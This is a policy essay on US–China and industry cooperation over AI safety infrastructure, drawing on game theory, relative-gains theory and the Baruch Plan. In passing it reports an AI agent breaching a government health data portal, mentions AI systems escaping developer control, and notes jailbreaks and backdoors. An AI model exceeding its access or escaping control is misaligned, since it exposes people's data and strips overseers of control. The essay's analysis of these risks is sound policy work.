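# Why states and AI companies decline shared safety infrastructure, and what makes cooperation attractive to them

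## What shared safety infrastructure is and what joining it costs

Shared safety infrastructure is any standing arrangement that rivals use to reduce a danger they share. It can range from a telephone line for reporting accidents to a laboratory that several governments own and run. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification in several projects, including the Joint Verification Experiment, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). Verification means judging from evidence whether a party keeps an agreement, and monitoring means gathering that evidence.

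People may use an AI model to plan a biological or cyber attack, and an AI system that acts on its own may escape its developers' control. Either harm can begin in one company or country and spread to others. Concern centres on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

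Joining a shared arrangement requires members to do more than run their own affairs responsibly. Each member gives up some information, time or money, and sometimes part of its freedom of action, the ability to decide alone what to build, when to release it and how to use it.

### Who the actors are

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, describe their contest differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only the US government promotes the idea of a race to superintelligence, an AI system that would greatly exceed human performance at almost every intellectual task. American opponents of a pause cite as proof of a race the roadmap towards superintelligence announced by the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's plan is weak evidence of what the Chinese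 government intends. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November.

Most smaller states build no frontier models but are affected by other countries' models. Australia, for example, said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Some of these states supply expertise that the larger ones use. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, and a Singaporean foundation makes software for testing models.

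Frontier AI companies hold most of the knowledge and the models themselves. Six of them (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell the processors these companies use to train their models. Outside evaluators such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research test models and safeguards, and usually need a company's permission.

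States and AI companies share most of their motives, but a government can compel a company. For example, Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China and allows some, such as Nvidia's H200, only under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is the American administration's current term for AI). Governments may need to use this power at home before they can cooperate abroad. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says the American and Chinese governments would both need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before either could warn the other.

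Nobody has that authority over a great power. Other states can make refusal expensive for Washington or Beijing through tariffs or export controls, but they cannot order either to sign a treaty or admit an inspector. In November 2026 President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and no court or agency could overrule him on behalf of the rest of the world. Smaller states are also sovereign, but a great power can often pressure them into complying.

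### Five kinds of arrangement

The lightest arrangement is a warning channel, through which members tell one another about dangers they have found. The six companies signed such an agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's safeguards);
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in chemical weapons or cyberattack.

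Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. A member contributes staff time and some embarrassing information, since reporting a jailbreak means admitting that its own defences failed. In return, it receives the discoveries of five competitors, and it still makes every decision about its own products. The Frontier Model Forum says that the first year brought concrete improvements across member firms, but this is the participants' own account and includes no figures. Its brief says that members stop sharing when they fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It therefore advises against rules under which sharing a warning would automatically trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The counterpart between governments is the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026.

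Outside evaluation goes further, because someone other than the developer examines and judges the system. In May 2026 the US government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that they build on 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies let the centre test models before release and may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A company gives up privacy and engineers' time, and it risks an unwelcome finding close to launch. In return it learns of faults its own staff missed and can point to an outside judgment. The deepest form uses embedded evaluators, outside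 assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise during development.

Monitoring of facilities or computing tracks the resources used to make a model rather than the model itself. Proposals usually focus on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, because large training runs need large data centres full of specialised chips. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that an AI laboratory measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same.

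A straightforward example of shared infrastructure between rival states, so far only proposed, is to have inspectors enter an AI data centre and certify how much computing power it holds. The host would bear the cost of access, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors could also learn about the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems around it. In return, the host would get the same access to its rival's data centres, so the two might reach an agreement that doesn't rely on promises alone.

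In joint safety research, members work on a common problem and share the results. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, have run a joint testing exercise. Those two countries are allies, and cooperation among rivals has so far been looser. The *International AI Safety Report* draws on an advisory panel nominated by countries that include China but not the United States. The panel comments on a summary of existing evidence and does not produce new techniques.

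The risks of joint safety research matter more to a state than the money and researchers' time it takes. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a state that does such research with a rival. The work may make AI more capable everywhere, since some safety techniques also make models more useful. It may help the rival more than the state itself. It may expose secrets outside AI; for example, researchers cannot estimate the danger of AI cyberattacks without studying the networks an attacker would hit. And a partner with bad intentions may plant a hidden weakness (a "backdoor") in whatever the two sides build. A state that later withdraws cannot take back a method its rival has learned. In return for these risks, members gain expertise they lack and results that both sides have reason to trust. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on research into verification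 and shared protocols than on joint infrastructure or joint testing of models.

Joint development under common control requires the most from its members. They would build advanced AI in one project, and none could decide alone what to build or when to use it. They would also contribute money, talent and secrets on a large scale. In return, they would share in the result and no longer have to race one another. No such project exists for frontier AI. The example in the literature is a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites among the more far-reaching ideas for cooperation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

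### Two games

Whether joining is worthwhile depends partly on what the rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has two simple models of this problem, in which two parties each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows what one party receives. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---:|---:|
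| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains and the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival restrains | 5 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A side gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining if its rival restrains, and 2 by racing and 0 by restraining if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both restrained. Assurance that the rival will restrain does not help, because a side that was certain of it would still do better by racing.

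The trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, changes only the payoff for racing alone, which is now 3, less than the payoff for joint restraint. A party therefore races only if it expects the other to race. Good evidence that the rival will hold back can be enough to prevent a race, and so can a conditional commitment, which is a promise to accept a limit if named rivals accept it too.

The evidence that a rival will hold back need not be perfect. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, *p* would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. If a mutual race becomes more dangerous, so that it is worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold in the trust dilemma falls to one half. This is why Katzke and Futerman argue that the worse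 a race would be, the less reliable verification has to be.

Resolving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs. A penalty worth 2 on whoever races alone would cut that side's payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the game into a trust dilemma. A government can impose such a penalty on companies, but no authority can impose one on two great powers, so they have to deter each other. If one discovers that the other is cheating, it can start racing too, which ends the cheat's payoff of 5. That threat works if monitoring catches the cheating early and the lead gained in the meantime is not decisive.

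Katzke and Futerman argue that, in game-theory terms, superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from a premise held by those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, loss of control over the system would threaten the country that built it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy. A lone winner would face all three dangers, so it should prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

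Their argument applies less to ordinary AI, and they expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They also show how a frightened state might race despite knowing the danger. Washington might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally fatal, it will build its own. Assurance that lowered its estimate for China below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

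*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, models two states that each either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the prize for winning, the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and above all how much harm losing control would do. When that harm looks small, both race, especially if they are close to level. When it looks larger, the game can become a trust dilemma, and when it looks very large, each state pauses whatever its rival does. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

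The 15 per cent is an estimate from surveys of experts, but governments in the model act on the cost they perceive. Two states facing the same technology could therefore be playing different games if one takes loss of control less seriously. Companies face a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues asked how a developer could verify that its competitors follow best practice rather than cutting corners to gain an advantage.

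### Three kinds of refusal

An actor that declines to join may be refusing to be bound, to be watched or to share. Refusing to be bound means rejecting a limit or someone else's right to decide. Refusing to be watched means not letting others collect evidence about what the actor does. Refusing to share means keeping its knowledge, its models or the gains from them to itself.

Past agreements show that states can accept limits, allow inspection or share technology separately. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, but neither side admitted inspectors to check this. Members of the Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory without accepting any cap on their forces. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised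 nuclear detonation, with no limits or inspections attached, because it also benefited from Soviet weapons being safe.

Current disputes over AI often mix objections to being bound, being watched, and sharing. President Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" is a refusal to be bound, and his wish not to share America's technological lead with China is a refusal to share, yet he still agreed to an incident channel. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These companies object to being watched because they fear sharing by accident, so they might accept the same tests under stricter confidentiality.

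Monitoring that reveals less can win over a state that fears inspectors, but not one that rejects the limit they would be checking. An actor's public reason for declining may not be the deciding one, because complaining about intrusive inspectors is easier than admitting that it doesn't want to stop the restricted activity. One way to find out is to offer a less intrusive inspection and see whether the actor still objects.

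## Keeping a lead: why an actor that believes it is ahead refuses

On 26 September 2026, two days after meeting Xi Jinping in the Oval Office, President Trump said he would rather not "integrate" American and Chinese work on AI. Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The argument behind that remark has four premises:

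1. We are ahead.
2. The lead will last.
3. We can turn the lead into decisive power.
4. Sharing our work or slowing down would erode the lead.

An actor that accepts all four has a reason to refuse most shared arrangements, even with a rival it expects to keep its word.

American officials have treated their country's lead in AI as a safety measure in itself, which leaves less need for a shared one. On 13 September Trump said that the United States was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also expected victory to help with the technology's risks. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that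 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The lead also has commercial value. Trump said on 29 September that governing AI jointly with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposed a moratorium and heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China".

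It is hard to tell how much Trump's position depends on the lead, because he also denies the danger. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), which gives a fuller account of his September remarks, reports that he compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed "hoaxes". Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would see little point in a safety agreement even if their country were behind.

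Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the danger seriously but accepts much of the argument for keeping a lead. On 12 September he called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. But Amodei wrote that American companies could slow only by as much as their lead over China allowed, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He also wanted that lead to be as large as possible. He would therefore accept a limit that bound his American competitors only if it did not let China pass them.

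### China's reply

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). He wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development. He criticised the people calling for a slowdown but did not say whether China would join one. Wilkins (2026), in *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*, noted that the answer was brief compared with those on other topics.

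Amodei had given Beijing grounds for suspicion, because the same essay warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector, according to the Associated Press article *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If China slowed down while the chip controls stayed in place, it would be agreeing to remain behind.

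Chinese officials don't dismiss the danger as Trump does. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Xi says the technology must develop under human control. In public, they object mainly to the terms of cooperation they are offered.

China may also expect its position to improve. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. An actor that is behind but believes it can catch up has its own reason to refuse a limit, because the limit would take effect before it had done so.

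### Relative gains

If each side counted only its own benefit, neither would turn down a deal that helped both. Scholars of international relations explain such refusals by relative gains, meaning what an actor gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains from it. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the actor's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is how much the actor cares about the gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the actor after accounting for that gap. Having no deal is worth zero.

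Suppose an exchange of safety research would gain the United States 10 and China, which has more to learn, 14. Let k be the weight the United States gives to the 4-point gap. If k is 1, the United States values the deal at 10 − 1 × 4 = 6, so it joins. If k is 3, it values the deal at 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, so it refuses, although it would have gained 10. The decision changes at k = 2.5. Grieco expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies, which fits the fact that the American and British institutes test models together while the United States and China do not.

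Changing the deal can help even if k stays the same. If the two sides left out some of the research that China wanted, China's gain would fall from 14 to 12, and the deal would be worth 4 to the United States at k = 3. A leader that refuses a broad exchange may therefore accept a narrower one.

Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), objected that a fixed k, the weight a state gives to gaps in gains, assumes the concern it is meant to explain. The states in his model care only about their own gains, but a gap still matters when the side that gains more could use its advantage in a war. If war would cost too much to be worth fighting, the gap stops mattering and cooperation becomes possible. Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China extremely costly, so on Powell's reasoning each could tolerate the other gaining somewhat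 more from AI, unless AI made nuclear retaliation ineffective.

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) showed that the effect weakens as the number of actors grows. When there are only two, one side's relative gain is the other's relative loss, but when there are many, two that cooperate can both gain on everyone outside the deal. In the example above, suppose the actor has four rivals, only one joins, and the actor compares itself with the average of all four. The rivals gain an average of 3.5, less than the actor's own 10, so the deal is worth 29.5 to the actor even at k = 3.

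Snidal's point applies better to companies than to the United States and China. An AI company that exchanges warnings with one competitor may improve its position against several others. The United States compares itself mainly with China, so the presence of other countries does little to reduce its concern.

### How large the lead is

American models led in every comparison below, but the size of their lead depends on the test. The figures come from Inc. Russia, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Several compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight.

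| When in 2026 | Comparison | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, tested by the US standards institute NIST | about 8 months | Inc. Russia |
| September | Open-weight models and the frontier, estimated by Mozilla | 3–6 months | Tom's Hardware |
| September | Best American and Chinese scores on the LiveBench test, 83.4 and 81.1 | about 3 per cent | The Business Times |
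| By November | China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, compared by Epoch AI | 6–7 months | Tom's Hardware |
| November | Best American and Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index, 65 and 47 | 18 points | Tom's Hardware |

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the American lead on LiveBench at 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Yet only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and the Bloomberg analyst warned that such rankings shift.

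On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scored 28 per cent below the best American one. Part of that gap arose because the index recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes up facts. American companies had also released stronger models since September. The 28 per cent figure doesn't measure how long China would need to catch up.

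The estimates in months, which range from three to eight, are more useful for judging a race. They compare different models and extend to different dates, so they cannot show whether the lead grew between April and November. They do support the claim that America is ahead, but whether it is ahead "by a lot" depends on what an actor can do with a lead of a few months.

### Whether the lead will last

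The case for a lasting lead rests mostly on chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Rubin processor can perform up to 50 quadrillion calculations a second when running a model, while Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion at low precision. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, including those on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced processors.

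American companies are also trying to stop distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American security agencies accuse Chinese developers of using it aggressively to copy American models. China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusation groundless and says many companies use the technique. The gap could grow to a projected nine months if the new defences work.

Chinese developers are adapting to the restrictions. DeepSeek is working with Huawei on software for Ascend chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence credits part of China's progress to models better suited to domestic hardware. Its analyst doubts that American supremacy can last. Katzke and Futerman note that a rival could also close much of the gap cheaply by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The Soviet Union obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite the project's secrecy.

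An actor with a lasting lead might still be unwilling to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to accept a slowdown. Nobody could name a sufficient lead, though several had said that stricter controls on China would make them more comfortable with slowing down. Qian concludes that in practice the answer seems to be "the larger, the better".

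Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues that this anxiety survives because people confuse the capabilities of models with other Chinese strengths, such as electricity and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra electricity can't make up for missing chips. As for talent, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. Qian may understate how fast China could catch up if the chip controls failed. But the interviews reveal a gap in the leader's argument, because widening the lead won't bring the leader any closer to accepting a limit if no lead is ever large enough.

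### Whether a lead brings decisive power

A better model can help a country's companies and armed forces without letting it dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI would have to produce a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match gradual progress or disrupt it before it was complete. It would also have to remove the rival's ability to threaten a credible nuclear counterattack.

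A six-month lead would matter enormously if such a leap took three months. If the benefits of AI instead spread slowly through the economy, as those of electricity did, the same lead might bring some sales but little military power, and the country that adopted the technology best could gain more than the country that invented it. None of the tests in the table measures how quickly either country could turn a model into military strength, so the premise behind Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is the one with the least evidence.

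Companies can gain a lot from a much smaller lead than a state would need for military superiority, because a slightly better model may win customers and investment. But their leads are less secure, because their nearest competitors are other American companies with access to similar chips. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have models that rank between Anthropic's and the best Chinese one.

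### Whether cooperation would erode the lead

Joint development would give a rival the leader's methods, so Trump has some reason to fear integration. A warning about an escaped AI agent would reveal much less. The White House announced the channel for AI incidents the day before Trump spoke against integration, and the administration later expanded the dialogue. In November Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

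Later that month, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. He argued that this had "nothing to do with competition". The promise committed the two countries to little. The leaders left it out of their written statements, VOA reported, and it did not require either country to train a weaker model. Nothing the administration has accepted so far reduces the American lead.

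Slowing down alone would use up some of the lead. If America were seven months ahead and paused for three, its lead would shrink to about four months if China continued at the same speed. If both countries paused for three months, the lead would still be seven. Amodei's limit on how far America can slow applies to slowing alone. Johnson's warning about losing the race also assumes that China would keep going, so it is a reason to doubt that China would comply with a mutual limit, not an objection to the limit itself.

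### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman use the leader's own premise to argue against the leader's position. If superintelligence would bring decisive power, they say, a state would have to survive the dangers of war, loss of control and a takeover at home to win.

A threatened rival might start with a limited attack, perhaps cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to escape this danger:

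- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing to build it, and the leader has no need to hurry.
- It keeps its progress secret. A project that needs enormous data centres, vast amounts of power and many researchers would be hard to hide.
- Its rivals believe they can win, so they prefer racing to fighting. This requires a close race, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.

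Espionage makes the leader's position worse. Rivals that can steal its work will keep pace and erase the lead, while those that can't have more reason to use force.

The conditions that would let AI give one actor decisive power also make loss of control more likely. A decisive lead requires AI to improve very fast, perhaps by automating its own research, and methods of control may not keep up. Competition then pushes governments to move people and money from safety work to capability work.

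Katzke and Futerman direct their warning about a domestic takeover at Americans who want to win the race in order to protect democracy. A project run quickly and secretly would leave the public and its representatives little chance to set limits on the people in charge.

They add that inspectors could check for a superintelligence project more easily than for military AI in general, so they see mutual restraint as a practical alternative to racing.

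This reasoning works only on a government that accepts its premises. Trump accepts part of one, that victory in AI is decisive, but rejects the danger. Katzke and Futerman can answer that he is inconsistent, since a machine powerful enough to overwhelm China would endanger its owner if it went wrong. But by winning he may mean only better products, a stronger economy and some military advantage. Katzke and Futerman describe the general pursuit of technological advantage as the dominant American view and distinguish it from a race to superintelligence. Their case against racing has much less force against the pursuit of advantage.

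A government could also believe in superintelligence and think it can win safely. It might use a large lead to pause before the most dangerous stage, finish its safety work and then continue. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he calls the lead over autocracies "breathing room". Katzke and Futerman would reply that a rival facing certain defeat is the most likely to attack. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They cite a war game in which losing players often turned to military conflict, but players do not face the consequences of a real nuclear exchange. A Chinese government that expected American retaliation might prefer to negotiate or steal the model.

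The argument that states face a trust dilemma also assumes, disputably, that governments care above all about survival and do not seek dominance for its own sake. A government that valued dominance highly could prefer winning alone to mutual restraint even after counting the dangers, which would turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. The domestic danger is an especially weak deterrent to the people deciding, because they may expect to be in control.

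Under this argument, a government that wants to race for decisive power still has to do more than claim a large lead. It has to explain how that lead can be large enough to leave time for safety without frightening its rivals into an attack.

### When a leader would accept a limit

A leader that is confident of staying ahead gains the least from a mutual limit, because it would give up a race it expects to win. An actor that is unsure who will lead gains more, because the limit protects it against losing.

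Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth −10, and that racing exposes each side to a danger worth −2 whoever wins. A mutual limit is worth 0 to both. A state that thinks it will win with probability *q* values the race at 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) − 2, or 20*q* − 12, so it prefers the limit if *q* is below 0.6. Two states that both see even odds will therefore accept the limit. A leader that is 90 per cent sure of winning values the race at 6 and refuses. At that level of confidence, it would accept only if it thought the danger was worse than −8.

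Two rivals can also both be too confident. If an American government and a Chinese government each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent, both will refuse, although at least one must be wrong. McGuire describes a similar case, in which one side leads and the other expects to catch up.

Better terms can win over a moderately confident leader. Suppose the limit preserves some of the leader's present advantage, so that the agreement is worth 3 to the leader and −3 to the follower. A leader that puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent now accepts, because the race is worth only 2 to it. A follower that agrees with this estimate also accepts, because it values the race at −6. But a follower that believes the odds are even values the race at −2 and rejects the agreement. Chip controls combined with a slowdown look like such an offer to Beijing, which is one reason it can reject a proposal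 that reassures Washington.

A leader should find a mutual limit more attractive as its lead shrinks, but it may try to widen the lead again instead. In 2026 the US government responded to Chinese progress mainly by tightening chip controls, a way to try to restore its lead without accepting any limits itself. A leader is more likely to negotiate once it doubts that such measures will work, or believes that winning would not protect it from the dangers of AI.

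## Keeping the final say: refusal to be bound by a common authority

A state may refuse to accept a common authority even when no rival would gain from it. In his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected international control of AI. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that he also promised to oppose global taxes and rejected the idea of a global government. A global tax would not give China a better AI model, so fear of losing a lead cannot explain that part of the speech. One way to separate this fear from the wish to keep the final say is to ask whether a state would still object if its rival gained nothing from the deal.

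Suppose every large training run needed a licence from an international body. A government that joined would give up its veto, since the body could refuse a licence over its objection. It would also lose control of timing, because its companies could not start until the licence arrived, even in an emergency. Finally, it would give up control over unforeseen uses. A government signing in 2026 could not know what it might want from an AI model in a war or pandemic ten years later, and the body might forbid it.

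A government may reject a common authority it expects to agree with most of the time, because it can't know in advance how that authority will use its power. Suppose it expects to agree with nine in ten decisions, each worth 2 to it, and to lose 30 on the tenth, which goes against it on something vital. The average decision is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2, so the government stays out, even with no rival in the calculation. If it could opt out of the worst decisions and limit the loss to 5, the average would be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3, and it would join. This is why states ask for vetoes and withdrawal clauses. But these clauses also make the arrangement less reliable for the other members, who know that the government may leave when it matters most.

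Companies and governments also fight over future uses of AI. Anthropic did not want the American military to have unrestricted use of its AI, and the Pentagon responded by blacklisting the company as a supply-chain risk. The journalist Julia Boorstin raised the dispute with Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, at the Milken Institute (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic wanted the other to decide what the military could do with a model. Anthropic was in the weaker position because a government can punish a company that refuses its terms.

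### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed putting the whole technology under an international authority. The United States, Britain and Canada had called for international control in November 1945, and the Soviet Union joined the effort the next month. In January 1946 the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission with 12 members.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how the US government prepared its proposal. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, took advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The government published their findings, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

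The consultants doubted that inspection alone could work. If countries ran their own uranium mines and processing plants, inspectors would have to prove that nobody was diverting material to a bomb, and a determined government could hide some. So they wanted an international authority to own and run all the dangerous activities, from mining uranium to making material that could fuel a weapon. Countries could keep safer work, such as research with small reactors. Inspection would then be simpler, because anyone else found doing the dangerous work would have no innocent explanation. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so a government seizing those on its own soil would alert the others without gaining a large head start.

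President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments for violations such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or interfering with its work. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted to stop them from using the veto to protect a violator. Acheson thought this addition would achieve little except to drive the Soviet Union away, because punishing a great power would in practice mean war, whatever the voting rule.

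Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after the matching stage of international control was in place. The treaty would specify the steps, and the commission would determine when each stage was complete, according to a news report of the commission's closing session collected in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

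The plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment and let a body with a Western majority decide when to move to the next stage. The Soviet Union would also have had to give the authority control of much of atomic power, a peaceful technology whose future was largely unknown. The United States would eventually have given up its bombs, but on a schedule it had drafted itself, and its scientists would still have known how to build them.

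Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which only the United States had. Moscow wanted to work out controls afterwards and to keep its veto. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), a popular history sympathetic to the Soviet side, says his draft allowed three months for the destruction.

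Six months of debate changed little. Gromyko said that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". At the end of December, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's terms, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto made adoption impossible. In March 1947 the council asked the commission to keep working, but by May 1948 the negotiators had admitted they were deadlocked. They suspended the talks in November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb.

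### Why the plan failed

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to show that Moscow moved some way towards accepting inspection. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because Moscow appeared to oppose any checking. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov suggested proposing permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later.

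This was a real change in the Soviet proposal. Molotov went further in December, when he said that the veto would not hinder the inspectors' daily work. The Soviet government had become more willing to accept inspection, at least on paper. It was still unwilling to let others decide the consequences, and Molotov left punishment to the Security Council, where his government could block it.

Holloway cautions that none of this proves that Stalin or Molotov wanted an agreement or thought one possible. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and he also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. A coherent counter-proposal helped with that whether or not anyone accepted it. Gromyko concluded about forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

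American diplomats reached a similar view at the time. The US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, on its OSTI website, cites an embassy analysis that found no Soviet intention to abandon its "own gigantic atomic research project". It also recounts a rare private exchange in which the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union was not interested in the American proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. His remark comes close to plainly stating a wish to keep the final say, though a diplomat's private remark does not settle what Stalin thought.

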